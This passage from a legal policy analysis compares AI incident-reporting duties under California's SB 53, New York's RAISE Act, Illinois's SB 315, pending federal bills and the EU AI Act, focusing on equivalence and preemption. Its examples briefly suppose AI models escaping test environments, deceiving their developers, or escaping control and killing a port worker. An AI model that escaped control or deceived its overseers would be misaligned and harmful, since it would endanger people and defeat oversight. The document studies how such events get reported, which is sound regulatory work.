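| New York's DFS office | 4 February, 9 a.m. |
| SEC | 8 February |
| Cal OES | 16 February |

None of these reports replaces another. A developer that reported everything to CISA on 2 February but sent nothing to the DFS office would violate the RAISE Act two days later. The extra work is modest, since both states ask for only four items and the developer could reuse most of its text. The larger risk is that a company's lawyers assume the federal filing is enough.

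### A provision for later, or an offer with no effect

When California's legislators passed the clause in 2025, no federal standard existed that could qualify under it, and they almost certainly knew this. In his signing statement, quoted in Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025), Newsom offered SB 53 as a blueprint "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal AI policy framework". On this reading, the clause sensibly provides for law that does not exist yet. It does little harm in the meantime, because it reduces nobody's duties, and federal officials can use it as a rough specification of what the states would accept.

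A sceptic would answer that the equivalence clauses are worth nothing while nobody can use them, and that a federal standard seems unlikely soon. Newsom's September 2026 order cites "inaction by Congress" (State of California). The same month, Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, judged federal regulation unlikely because President Trump wanted to speed up AI development. Trump's December 2025 order also set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, as Spangler noted. Since his administration wants fewer state rules, it has little obvious reason to write a standard that would help those rules work smoothly.

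Companies have meanwhile started to align with the states. On the day the Illinois House passed the state's frontier AI bill, OpenAI released a governance framework designed to meet the requirements of California, New York and Illinois, according to Crowell & Moring. The firm thinks the three states have in effect created a national framework. If so, they did it by copying one another's statutes, with no help from the federal-equivalence clauses.

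In December 2026 the clauses do not save any developer a report, and they have not harmonised anything. But sceptics exaggerate how much has to happen before the clauses can start to work. Congress does not need to pass any of the bills before it, and no federal agency needs to adopt a binding rule. CAISI could publish a few pages of voluntary guidance, meant to reduce catastrophic risk, that asked developers to report the same four kinds of incident within 72 hours of forming a reasonable belief, and within 24 hours in an emergency. Both states could designate that guidance. An administration that prefers voluntary measures might accept it more easily than a statute, and developers who want to file only one report have a reason to ask for it.

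A more serious obstacle is that California may lengthen its list of reportable incidents before a federal standard is designated, as the Governor recommended in November 2026. A federal agency that wanted its guidance to stay equivalent would do better to start with a broader list that includes escapes from test environments, even when no one is hurt.

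## Whether pending federal bills would qualify or displace the clauses

Congress could supply the missing federal standard itself. The three main federal proposals of 2026 all deal with incident reporting, but none has become law. The strongest candidate is the FRONTIER Act, whose reporting duty would meet both California's test and New York's. But the bill would also stop states from enforcing their own reporting laws, so a designation would have no effect.

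### The Great American AI Act draft

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Sponsors publish such drafts to collect comments before introducing a bill. LawAI, a legal research group, wrote that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preempting state AI laws. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a separate bill on frontier models, the FRONTIER Act, so the June draft now matters mainly as an alternative Congress could return to.

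According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the draft, section 111 would require developers to report a critical safety incident to CAISI within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports too. The summary does not list which events count as critical safety incidents, but *A view from DC*, a column from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the draft's scope as "remarkably similar" to that of the state laws.

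Section 121 would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would not affect laws on the use or deployment of AI. A state could argue that a duty to report an injury caused by a released model concerns deployment and is therefore not preempted. The sponsors evidently disagreed, since Roll Call reported that a document from Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". The draft does not distinguish that term from preemption.

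California could probably designate this reporting duty if its own law were still in force, since both deadlines are 15 days. New York could not, because its own deadline is far shorter. The draft's penalties, at up to $1 million per violation per day, are much heavier than the states', but they would not make the duty qualify in New York. The clauses compare reporting standards or requirements, and heavier penalties would not shorten the draft's deadline.

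According to the official summary, the three-year limit applies only to the preemption, so the federal reporting duty would continue after the preemption expired. If Congress had enacted the draft on 1 March 2027, the clauses would have had no effect until 1 March 2030, when both state reporting duties would have become enforceable again. Cal OES could then have designated the federal rule, and a developer that opted in would have reported to CAISI and New York, but not to California.

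### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte, Trahan and four other members of the House introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026, according to Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records only the bill's introduction and its referral to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, two days after the RAISE Act takes effect, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

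A separate AI Incident Reporting Act, H.R. 9477, is in the same position. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists one Republican sponsor and a referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 25 June.

#### What developers would report

Between June and July, the sponsors replaced California's reporting deadline with New York's. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives a frontier developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one has occurred. The report goes to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Both small and large developers must report, as they must under the California and New York laws.

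The bill's list of incidents has the same four headings as the state laws but requires harm under only one of them, the materialisation of a catastrophic risk. A developer would have to report any unauthorised access to a model's weights and any loss of control of a model, whether or not anyone is hurt. The theft of weights that neither state requires a developer to report would therefore be reportable federally. The July 2026 hack of Hugging Face would most likely be reportable too, although the bill does not define loss of control.

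In an emergency, the bill requires the developer to notify a law enforcement agency with jurisdiction within 24 hours of discovering the incident. The states also accept notice to a public safety agency, so the federal rule is slightly narrower. The bill's 72-hour duty applies "except as provided" in the emergency rule, so a developer could argue that calling the local police replaces the report to the Under Secretary. The one federal office set up to understand these incidents would then not receive reports of the most urgent ones. State law has a similar ambiguity, so this would probably not prevent a designation, but Congress should fix it anyway.

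Both states could designate this duty under the ordinary meaning of their clauses. The bill covers the same developers, lists more events than either state does, and sets a deadline that equals New York's and is 12 days shorter than California's. The form includes the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it arose from internal use, and the Under Secretary can add to it. The purpose condition is also easy to meet because the bill is about catastrophic risk from frontier models.

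#### What would happen to state reporting laws

Section 9 prohibits states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, one of which is reporting safety and security incidents to any state or other government body. Its exceptions cover generally applicable laws, the protection of minors and a few other subjects, but none would cover a duty to report to Cal OES or the DFS office. The prohibition has no end date, unlike the preemption in the June draft.

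The word "new" in section 9 is ambiguous. If it means obligations created after the federal act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act would survive, and section 9 would block only later additions, such as the longer list of incidents that Newsom has recommended. If it means obligations beyond the federal ones, the equivalence clauses could matter. California could argue that it requires nothing extra from a developer that follows a designated federal rule. New York would have more trouble making that argument because it also requires a copy.

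The sponsors intended neither reading. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as examples of the statutes section 9 targets. Section 9 also bans enforcing such laws as well as adopting them, which suggests that it covers existing ones. A court would probably hold that section 9 displaces both states' reporting duties, though Congress could avoid the litigation by deleting one word.

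A more practical problem is that section 9 would take effect on enactment, but the Under Secretary would have 180 days after that to set up the mandatory federal reporting system. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the state duties would end that day and the federal system might not open until 28 August. A developer that discovered in June that someone had altered its model's weights, and that a worker had been injured as a result, would have no state report to make and perhaps no way to file a federal one. The 24-hour rule would still apply if someone were in danger, because it doesn't depend on the new system. Congress could close this gap by having section 9 take effect on the day the reporting system opens.

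### The bill Anthropic circulated

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Nobody has introduced it. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft translated the company's policy proposals into legislative language and had been shared with "a small number of congressional offices". *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his statement.

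Unlike New York's 72-hour deadline, the draft's applies to independent evaluators, who would periodically assess a laboratory and its models. Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Because this duty falls on evaluators and concerns harm that has not happened yet, it is not a standard for developers' incident reports. Press accounts of the draft describe no deadline for developers.

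Anthropic's leaked draft AI safety bill would preempt some state laws on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thought its preemption mostly resembled the FRONTIER Act's and would reach SB 53 and the RAISE Act. He also objected that the draft does not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules once the state laws were preempted.

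Anthropic's public position has shifted. In June 2026 it asked Congress not to block state AI laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risk, according to Sunil's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026). After the October leak, Cimino conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. On 7 December, chief executive Dario Amodei went further and wrote that federal rules should mainly be a minimum that states can exceed, as the Chinese technology news outlet 凤凰网科技 reported in *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026). A bill written on that principle would treat the states very differently from the leaked one.

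### The proposals against the state rules

The first table sets out the reporting terms. The second gives the result if each agency applied its equivalence test to them.

| | California | New York | June draft | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | All frontier developers | All frontier developers within the act's scope | Developers | All frontier developers | Evaluators; no developer duty described |
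| What they report | Four kinds of incident, three of which require harm | The same four | Critical safety incidents | Four kinds of incident, one of which requires harm | Imminent risks found in an assessment |
| To whom | Cal OES | DFS office | CAISI | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Commerce Department |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 15 days | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 72 hours from the end of the assessment |
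| Emergency notice | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours | 24 hours, to law enforcement | None described |
| Effect on state reporting laws | Not applicable | Not applicable | Three-year preemption, if they regulate "development" | Preemption with no end date | Preemption, with wording under revision |

| Proposal | Could California designate it? | Could New York designate it? | What stands in the way |
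|---|---|---|---|
| June draft | Probably | No | Preemption for three years, and the 15-day deadline in New York |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, if state law survived | Yes, if state law survived | Its own section 9 |
| Anthropic's draft | Not on the reported terms | Not on the reported terms | No known standard for developers' incident reports, and preemption |

### If Congress expressly displaces the state duties

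A clause that deems a developer compliant with a state duty has no purpose once the duty is unenforceable. Cal OES could still designate the FRONTIER Act by regulation, and a developer could still send in a declaration, but neither would change what the developer had to do.

California could not use the clause's breach provision to keep a role for itself either. If a developer declared its intent to follow the federal rule and then reported an incident two days late, the attorney general could not sue under SB 53, because section 9 forbids the state from enforcing obligations about incident reporting.

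The states would instead get whatever role Congress gave them. Under the FRONTIER Act, a state attorney general can opt in to receive incident reports and can sue developers for breaking the federal rule. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a long delay could cost more than under either state law. Small developers would be liable too. Only the attorney general has the right to receive reports, so Cal OES and the DFS office would depend on the attorney general to share them, if federal rules allowed it.

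### If Congress leaves state law standing

The clauses would finally have a practical effect if a federal law expressly let states keep their own reporting duties. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act's reporting rule with such a provision in place of section 9, both states could designate the rule, and developers that opted in would no longer have to file separate state reports.

A federal minimum like the one Amodei suggests would qualify under the state clauses only if it were strict enough. If a federal law allowed 30 days for reports and let states require more, both state laws would remain in force, but neither agency could sensibly call the federal law equivalent. Developers would then have to file an extra report that they couldn't combine with the others. Supporters of a federal minimum who also want less paperwork therefore have a reason to make it at least as strict as New York's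 law.

The agencies would also have to watch for later changes to the federal and state rules. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary raise, but not lower, the computing threshold of 10^26 operations by regulation. A rise to 10^27 would release some developers from the federal duty while the states still required their reports. A longer state list of incidents might not end the equivalence, because the federal list already includes a loss of control that injures nobody, the sort of incident California is considering adding.

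### If Congress is silent

The hardest case is a federal reporting law that does not mention state law. A developer could argue that the federal law displaces the state duty by implication. American courts accept this argument in three situations: a company cannot obey both laws, the state law obstructs Congress's goals, or Congress has regulated a field so thoroughly that it has left no room for state law.

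The law firm Morrison Foerster argues that the equivalence clauses make such a finding less likely by easing overlapping burdens. It cites no court decisions, so its argument still needs to be checked against case law.

The clauses add little to a developer's ability to obey both federal and state law, because it can usually file two reports. They would matter if a federal rule prohibited developers from sharing incident details with anyone but the federal government, though New York's copy requirement would still conflict with that rule.

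A state law can be preempted for obstructing Congress's purpose even if companies can obey both it and federal law. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that restricted state purchases from companies doing business with Burma. Congress had imposed its own sanctions and given the President control over them. Companies could comply with both sets of rules, and both were meant to pressure the same regime, but the state law interfered with the method Congress had chosen.

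Whether a federal reporting law displaces the clauses would depend mostly on its wording. If Congress wanted a single national reporting system, an optional route through a state agency might be incompatible with it, because the state can refuse to designate the federal rule and can revoke a designation if it later makes its own rule stricter. If Congress only wanted the federal government to learn about dangerous incidents quickly, an extra report to Sacramento would not interfere with that goal. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), the Supreme Court allowed a state to prosecute people for using stolen identities on tax forms and stressed that overlap between state and federal law does not by itself cause preemption.

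A federal-equivalence clause can reduce conflict between state and federal law, but it does little to protect a state law from field preemption, which does not require a conflict. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court considered a state law that made it a crime to violate federal alien-registration rules. Arizona had added no requirements of its own, but the Court still held the provision preempted because Congress had left no room in that field even for state laws that complemented the federal ones.

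Like Arizona's law, the equivalence clauses take a federal rule and make its breach a violation of state law. The states have good grounds to distinguish the case, because immigration is traditionally a federal subject while public safety is traditionally a state one, and because the provision applies only to developers that opt in. But if a court concluded that Congress had occupied the field of AI incident reporting, the state's rule would be preempted even though it borrows the federal standard.

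#### When the clause adds to the conflict

The breach provision could even help a developer show a conflict. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), patients sued a consultant under state law for allegedly misleading the Food and Drug Administration about bone screws. The Supreme Court rejected the claims because the relationship between a federal agency and the companies it regulates is a federal matter, and the agency needs to decide for itself how to respond to misleading information. A state lawsuit over a late or incomplete report to the Under Secretary would raise much the same concern.

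If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act without section 9, California's clause might conflict with the Act's rules for coordinating lawsuits. Under the U.S. House text, a state attorney general must normally notify federal officials before suing. If the U.S. Attorney General has already sued over the same violations, the state must wait, and if the federal suit comes second, the state's case is put on hold. California's clause has no such rules. After a designation, if a developer that had opted in missed the federal deadline, the state could sue it under state law for a separate state penalty while the federal case was still running. A court could reasonably think that Congress had not meant to allow this.

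However, the same bill lets state attorneys general see incident reports and enforce the federal duty, so it was clearly not meant to exclude states from the subject. And if Congress deleted section 9 before passing the bill, the states would argue that Congress had considered displacing their laws and decided against it.

#### The power to refuse

Morrison Foerster's argument is weakest before a state has used its power to designate a federal law, so a developer would benefit from suing early. It could sue as soon as the law took effect, while even a willing agency would need months to adopt a designation. Until then, the state could only promise the court that it would adopt one.

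The threat of a lawsuit would give Cal OES and the DFS office a strong reason to recognise a federal rule as strict as their own, because a refusal would be their opponents' best evidence of obstruction. The clauses might therefore protect the state laws mostly by giving officials an easy way to defer to the federal rule.

#### The reply from supporters of preemption

Supporters of preemption can answer that all this effort only makes a bad arrangement tolerable. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes an opinion article in which Obernolte and Trahan wrote that "risks created by AI don't stop at state lines", and that the most advanced systems are built in one state and used in all 50. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* reports that a summary from the lawmakers behind the FRONTIER Act listed incident reporting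 among the subjects that need uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork. On this view, a national standard should not need a state agency's permission, and an express preemption clause would settle questions that the equivalence clauses would leave to years of litigation.

They can add that states would keep a role under the FRONTIER Act, since their attorneys general would still have access to reports and the power to sue. However, a state could no longer write a different rule.

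Brad Carson, a critic of preemption and the president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the June draft turned the existing minimum in state law into "a federal ceiling", as Roll Call reported. In the same article, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another advocacy group, offered the more useful test that a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts. The June draft fails this test for New York because it would replace a 72-hour deadline with a 15-day one.

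On incident reporting alone, the FRONTIER Act comes close to qualifying under the state clauses. It would require developers to report more kinds of events than either state does, with a deadline as short as New York's and much shorter than California's. Its main defects are a possible 180-day gap at the start and a fixed list of reportable incidents. The Under Secretary could ask for more information about an incident, but only Congress could add a new kind to the list.

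## Duties the clauses do not cover, foreign rules, and Illinois's wider clause

If California and New York both designated a federal reporting standard, a large frontier developer that opted in would still have to produce a safety framework, transparency reports and regular summaries of its internal risks under each state's law. It could not satisfy either state by reporting an incident to the European Union, because neither clause recognises foreign law. Illinois's frontier AI law offers broader relief, but only under a federal standard that also addresses catastrophic risk and requires independent audits.

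### What a developer would still owe each state

The table lists the duties that would remain for a developer following a designated federal standard. "Large" refers to large frontier developers.

| Duty | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large developers | Large developers |
| Transparency reports | All, with more content from large developers | All, with more content from large developers |
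| Internal-use risk summaries | Large developers, quarterly by default | Large developers, quarterly by default |
| No false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All | All |
| Whistleblower duties | All, with more duties for large developers | None in the act |
| Disclosure statement and share of the state's costs | None | Large developers |
| Copies of federal incident reports | None | All that opt in |

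Opting in could create a little work. A framework must describe how the developer responds to critical safety incidents, so a developer that switches to federal reporting may need to revise its framework. If the change is material, California requires the developer to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, according to the statutory text on GovBuddy.

California's whistleblower duties protect "covered employees", the staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not prevent them from telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or about a violation of SB 53, or punish them for doing so. It must also notify them of these rights. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly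 updates to the person who raised the concern and quarterly briefings for officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused. Since missing a designated federal deadline violates SB 53, these protections would cover an employee who disclosed it.

New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. Employees in New York have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Crowell & Moring mistakenly list whistleblower protections among the duties that California, New York and Illinois all impose.

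A federal contract could relieve a developer of some of the duties in the table without any designation. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between the developer and a federal body. If a contract to supply a model to a federal agency prohibited the developer from disclosing its risk assessments of that model to anyone else, the developer could leave them out of its summaries to Cal OES. An agreement that only gives a federal agency access to models for testing would not have this effect, because the developer could honour it and still comply with SB 53.

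### How much duplication the clauses could remove

In a hypothetical year, a binding federal reporting rule is in force, and a large developer has one critical safety incident, sends internal-use summaries on the default schedule and has to renew its New York disclosure statement.

| Filing | No designation | Designated in both states, developer opts in |
|---|---|---|
| Federal incident report | 1 | 1 |
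| California incident report | 1 | 0 |
| New York incident report | 1 | 1 copy of the federal report |
| California internal-use summaries | 4 | 4 |
| New York internal-use summaries | 4 | 4 |
| New York disclosure statement | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **12** | **11** |

The clauses would remove one filing out of 12 and turn another into a copy. They would save nothing in a year without an incident. Most of the filings are internal-use summaries, so a clause that also covered them could remove up to eight more.

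This count slightly understates the clauses' value. An incident report is the one filing that a company has to write in a hurry, often while its engineers are still investigating, so being able to follow a single set of instructions matters more than the report's one-twelfth share of the paperwork suggests. The count also leaves out frameworks and transparency reports, but those cause little duplication. They are public documents, and a developer can use the same ones in both states if its framework is as detailed as New York requires.

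### Incident reporting in the European Union

The clauses accept only federal standards, not foreign law, international standards, or the laws of other states, so they are not general equivalence provisions. The exclusion matters most for EU law, which already requires many of the same companies to report incidents.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to companies that offer "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the EU's term for the most capable models, on the European market. Since August 2025 it has required them to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, one-tenth of the states' threshold. The EU also regulates less powerful general-purpose models, with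 lighter duties, although Crowell & Moring describe this figure as the threshold for general-purpose models.

A serious incident under the act is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

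The deadlines in days come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, not from Article 55. The Commission published the code in July 2025, and companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the act. The deadlines run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

| Event | First report under the EU code | When California and New York require a report |
|---|---|---|
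| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Only if the event is also a critical safety incident |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | For stolen weights, only if death or injury results |
| Death | 10 days | Only if a critical safety incident caused it |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | Only if the event is also a critical safety incident |

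After the first report, a company that has signed the code sends updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Neither state requires any follow-up. A company that hasn't signed still has to report under Article 55, but without a fixed deadline.

#### Why an EU report does not satisfy the states

Suppose a frontier model that runs cranes at a Belgian port escapes its developer's control and kills a worker. The developer learns this at 9 a.m. on Monday, 7 June 2027, and nobody else is in danger. California's duty covers "any critical safety incident pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", with no limit on where the harm occurs. New York's covers the incident too if the developer built, deployed or operated the model partly in that state. If California treats 7 June as the date of discovery, the developer has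 these deadlines:

- **New York's DFS office:** 9 a.m. on 10 June
- **The EU's AI Office:** 17 June
- **Cal OES:** 22 June

If the developer sent the AI Office a full report on 8 June and did nothing else, it would violate New York law two days later and California law after 22 June. Each state ordinarily requires a report to its own office, and no provision, including the federal option, lets a report to the AI Office replace it. The duties in both acts also apply in addition to any duties under "other law", a phrase broad enough to include EU law.

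The EU code would probably fail the equivalence test even if the states opened their clauses to foreign law. It allows ten days to report a death, which New York could not sensibly accept when its own limit is 72 hours. The code's deadlines would be less of a problem for California, since the longest is 15 days, but it has no general 24-hour rule for emergencies. If a model deceived its developer without causing harm, that would not clearly count as a serious incident under EU law. The EU's list of incidents is broader than the states' in other respects, especially on stolen weights and damage to infrastructure.

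California and New York could still bring in EU rules indirectly if a US agency published guidance that combined the EU's list of events with the states' list and used the shorter deadline for each. The states could then designate that document as federal guidance. Until such guidance exists, a developer can meet all of these deadlines except the states' 24-hour emergency rule by reporting everywhere within two days.

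### Weaker links to international rules

SB 53 gives some weight to foreign and international rules, but much less than it would give a designated federal standard. A large developer's framework must explain how it incorporates international standards, though the developer can choose which ones to use. Discussing the EU code in the framework could add to the developer's liability. If the framework commits the developer to the EU's five-day deadline for reporting stolen weights, missing that deadline could violate California law even where SB 53 itself would not require a report.

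The redaction rules make less allowance for foreign law. A developer can remove information from its published documents "to comply with any federal or state law", but the act does not mention foreign law. If EU law required a company to keep something confidential, the company would need another ground for redacting it, such as protecting trade secrets or cybersecurity.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update SB 53's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It has to consider similar thresholds in international standards as well as federal ones, but its duty to align applies only to definitions in federal laws and regulations. If Congress set a threshold of 10^27 operations, the department would have to start from that figure and justify any departure. But it could consider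 the EU's threshold of 10^25, decide that it would cover too many models and recommend no change.

The department must also consider whether companies can tell in advance that a definition will cover them, how simple the definition is to apply, and whether outsiders can check it. These questions will matter more as more models cross the current threshold. Crowell & Moring cites projections of about 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

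The review doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so it cannot bring California's list of reportable events closer to the EU's. Adopting the department's recommendations could make the same companies subject to state and federal law, but it would not let them file one report instead of two.

### An Illinois bill that would have accepted EU rules

At least one state bill would have given legal effect to a commitment under EU law. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444) would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. The protection would have applied only if the developer had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and had followed the protocol before releasing the model.

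A developer with a similar safety protocol could instead have qualified by agreeing "to be bound by" the safety and security requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, the article on codes of practice. It could also have qualified by agreeing to give a federal agency access to its models for research and evaluation. OpenAI had proposed essentially the same two options to California in 2025.

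The Illinois bill had no duty to report incidents, so it would not have let an EU report replace a state one. It is also an example of weak equivalence, because the EU option depended on the developer's agreement to be bound. The bill did not require a state agency to compare the EU's rules with the bill's, and it did not withdraw the protection if the developer later broke the EU's rules. It would also have accepted compliance with another state's substantially similar framework, which neither California's clause nor New York's does.

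The bill made little progress. Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) records that Senator Bill Cunningham filed it on 4 February 2026 and that it went back to the Senate's Assignments committee on 22 May. By then legislators were working on a different bill, SB 315, which recognises only federal standards.

### Illinois's SB 315

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same four kinds of critical safety incident as California and New York. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, as in New York, but must notify both the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security (the Illinois agency) and the state's attorney general.

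From 1 January 2028, large developers must publish frameworks and hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the act's section on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. Neither California nor New York requires such audits. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement and pay a fee, much as in New York, but must renew the statement every year instead of every two years.

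#### How the clause grew

The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed on 11 May, contained a clause that covered only incident reporting and used almost the same wording as California's. Eight days later, she filed a second amendment that replaced it with the wider clause that became law.

| | 11 May version | Enacted version |
|---|---|---|
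| Designation | The agency "may adopt rules" | The agency "shall designate on its website" |
| Role of the attorney general | The agency must consult | The agency must consult |
| What the federal document must address | Incident reporting, with the aim of reducing catastrophic risk | Incident reporting, catastrophic risk and independent audits |
| What the developer is deemed to comply with | "This Section" | "This Act" |
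| Breach of the federal standard | Violates the act | Violates the act |
| If the document stops qualifying | The agency must repeal its rule | The agency must issue "updated guidance documents" |

CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that the amendments to the bill drew on requests from the state emergency agency, the advocacy group Secure AI, Anthropic and Senate Republicans. It is not clear who asked for the wider clause, but the bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, did want federal action. The law firm Akerman quotes him saying that "the states shouldn't be doing this" and that laws like SB 315 make federal legislation more likely.

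#### Whether a federal standard can replace one duty at a time

Law firms describe Illinois's clause in different ways. Morrison Foerster write that following a designated federal standard satisfies the "corresponding requirements" of the Illinois act, which suggests that it could replace only some duties. Akerman and McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* (2026) treat following the standard as compliance with SB 315 as a whole. Wilson Sonsini stress that the federal standard must match Illinois's risk-assessment and audit duties as well as its reporting rule, and Davis Wright Tremaine call the audit requirement a fourth condition.

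Some of this disagreement disappears once one separates what a federal document must contain from what a developer gains by following it.

Section 17 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a designated document to meet "all of the following conditions". The document must have incident-reporting standards substantially equivalent to Illinois's or stricter. It must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk "in ways that are substantially equivalent to this Act". It must also require large developers to undergo independent audits of their risk assessments and incident reporting, on terms substantially equivalent to Illinois's or stricter. (The remaining condition only confirms that the document need not require reports to Illinois.) A federal rule that covers only incident reporting therefore cannot qualify, even as a substitute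 for the incident report. Morrison Foerster accept that a qualifying federal regime must include audits, so their reading differs only on what the developer gains.

The wording favours Akerman and McDonald Hopkins on that point. A developer that has declared its intent is deemed in compliance with "this Act" to the extent that it meets the federal standard. As in California's clause, "to the extent" refers to how well the developer follows the federal document and does not limit the relief to duties that the document also contains. The drafting history supports the same reading. When legislators moved the clause into its own section, they could have limited it to section 15, which contains the incident-reporting duty. They wrote "this Act" instead, and added conditions on risk and audits that make most sense if the relief is broader.

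Suppose a designated federal law covers incidents, risk assessments and audits but does not require a transparency report with each new model. On Morrison Foerster's reading, the developer would still have to produce that report under Illinois law, but on the better reading it would not if it complied fully with the federal law. The agency could avoid the problem by refusing to designate such a law, since it must be satisfied that the law addresses catastrophic risk in substantially equivalent ways.

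The broad reading probably has limits. Section 18 prohibits a large developer from operating in Illinois without a current disclosure statement and payment of the fee, "except as otherwise provided in this Section". That phrase suggests that only section 18 can create exceptions, so the developer would still have to register and pay. The limits are less clear for the whistleblower protections in the enrolled text. Read literally, "this Act" includes them, so a developer that fully complied with the federal rule could claim to be in compliance even after dismissing an employee for raising a safety concern. A court would very likely reject that argument, because a federal rule on reports and audits does not protect the employee. Even so, the legislature should have explicitly excluded those protections from the clause.

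#### Problems in the drafting

The audit condition may prevent federal guidance from qualifying. A document that only states standards can satisfy the reporting condition, as it can California's, but the audit condition calls for a document that "requires" audits, which voluntary guidance normally cannot do. An agency could reasonably reply that this reading would make the word "guidance" in the clause pointless, and that guidance becomes binding under state law once a developer opts in. A federal statute or regulation would still be a safer candidate.

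The audit condition also does not match the audit Illinois requires. The state's auditors check compliance with section 10, which covers frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries, but incident reports are in section 15. A federal audit must cover incident reporting to qualify, so a federal law that copied Illinois's audit rule word for word could fail to meet the condition.

Equivalence would be hard to judge even without these problems, because AI safety audits have no broadly recognised certification standards. TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". The Illinois agency would have the same difficulty comparing a federal audit with the state's own.

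The enacted clause is also vague about how a designation ends. Under the 11 May version, deemed compliance ended when the agency repealed its rule. The enacted version mentions only the developer's withdrawal, so a developer could argue that it keeps the relief even after the agency removes a weakened federal law from its website. The better reading is that the developer loses the relief, because the relief depends on following a "designated" law and a law the agency has removed is no longer designated.

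Publishing a designation on a website should be faster than California's full rulemaking procedure. However, Illinois's Administrative Procedure Act broadly defines a rule as an agency statement of general applicability that implements or prescribes law or policy. A challenger could argue that a designation fits this definition and needs public notice and comment. The agency must consult the attorney general but does not need the attorney general's consent.

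#### What the duty to designate achieves

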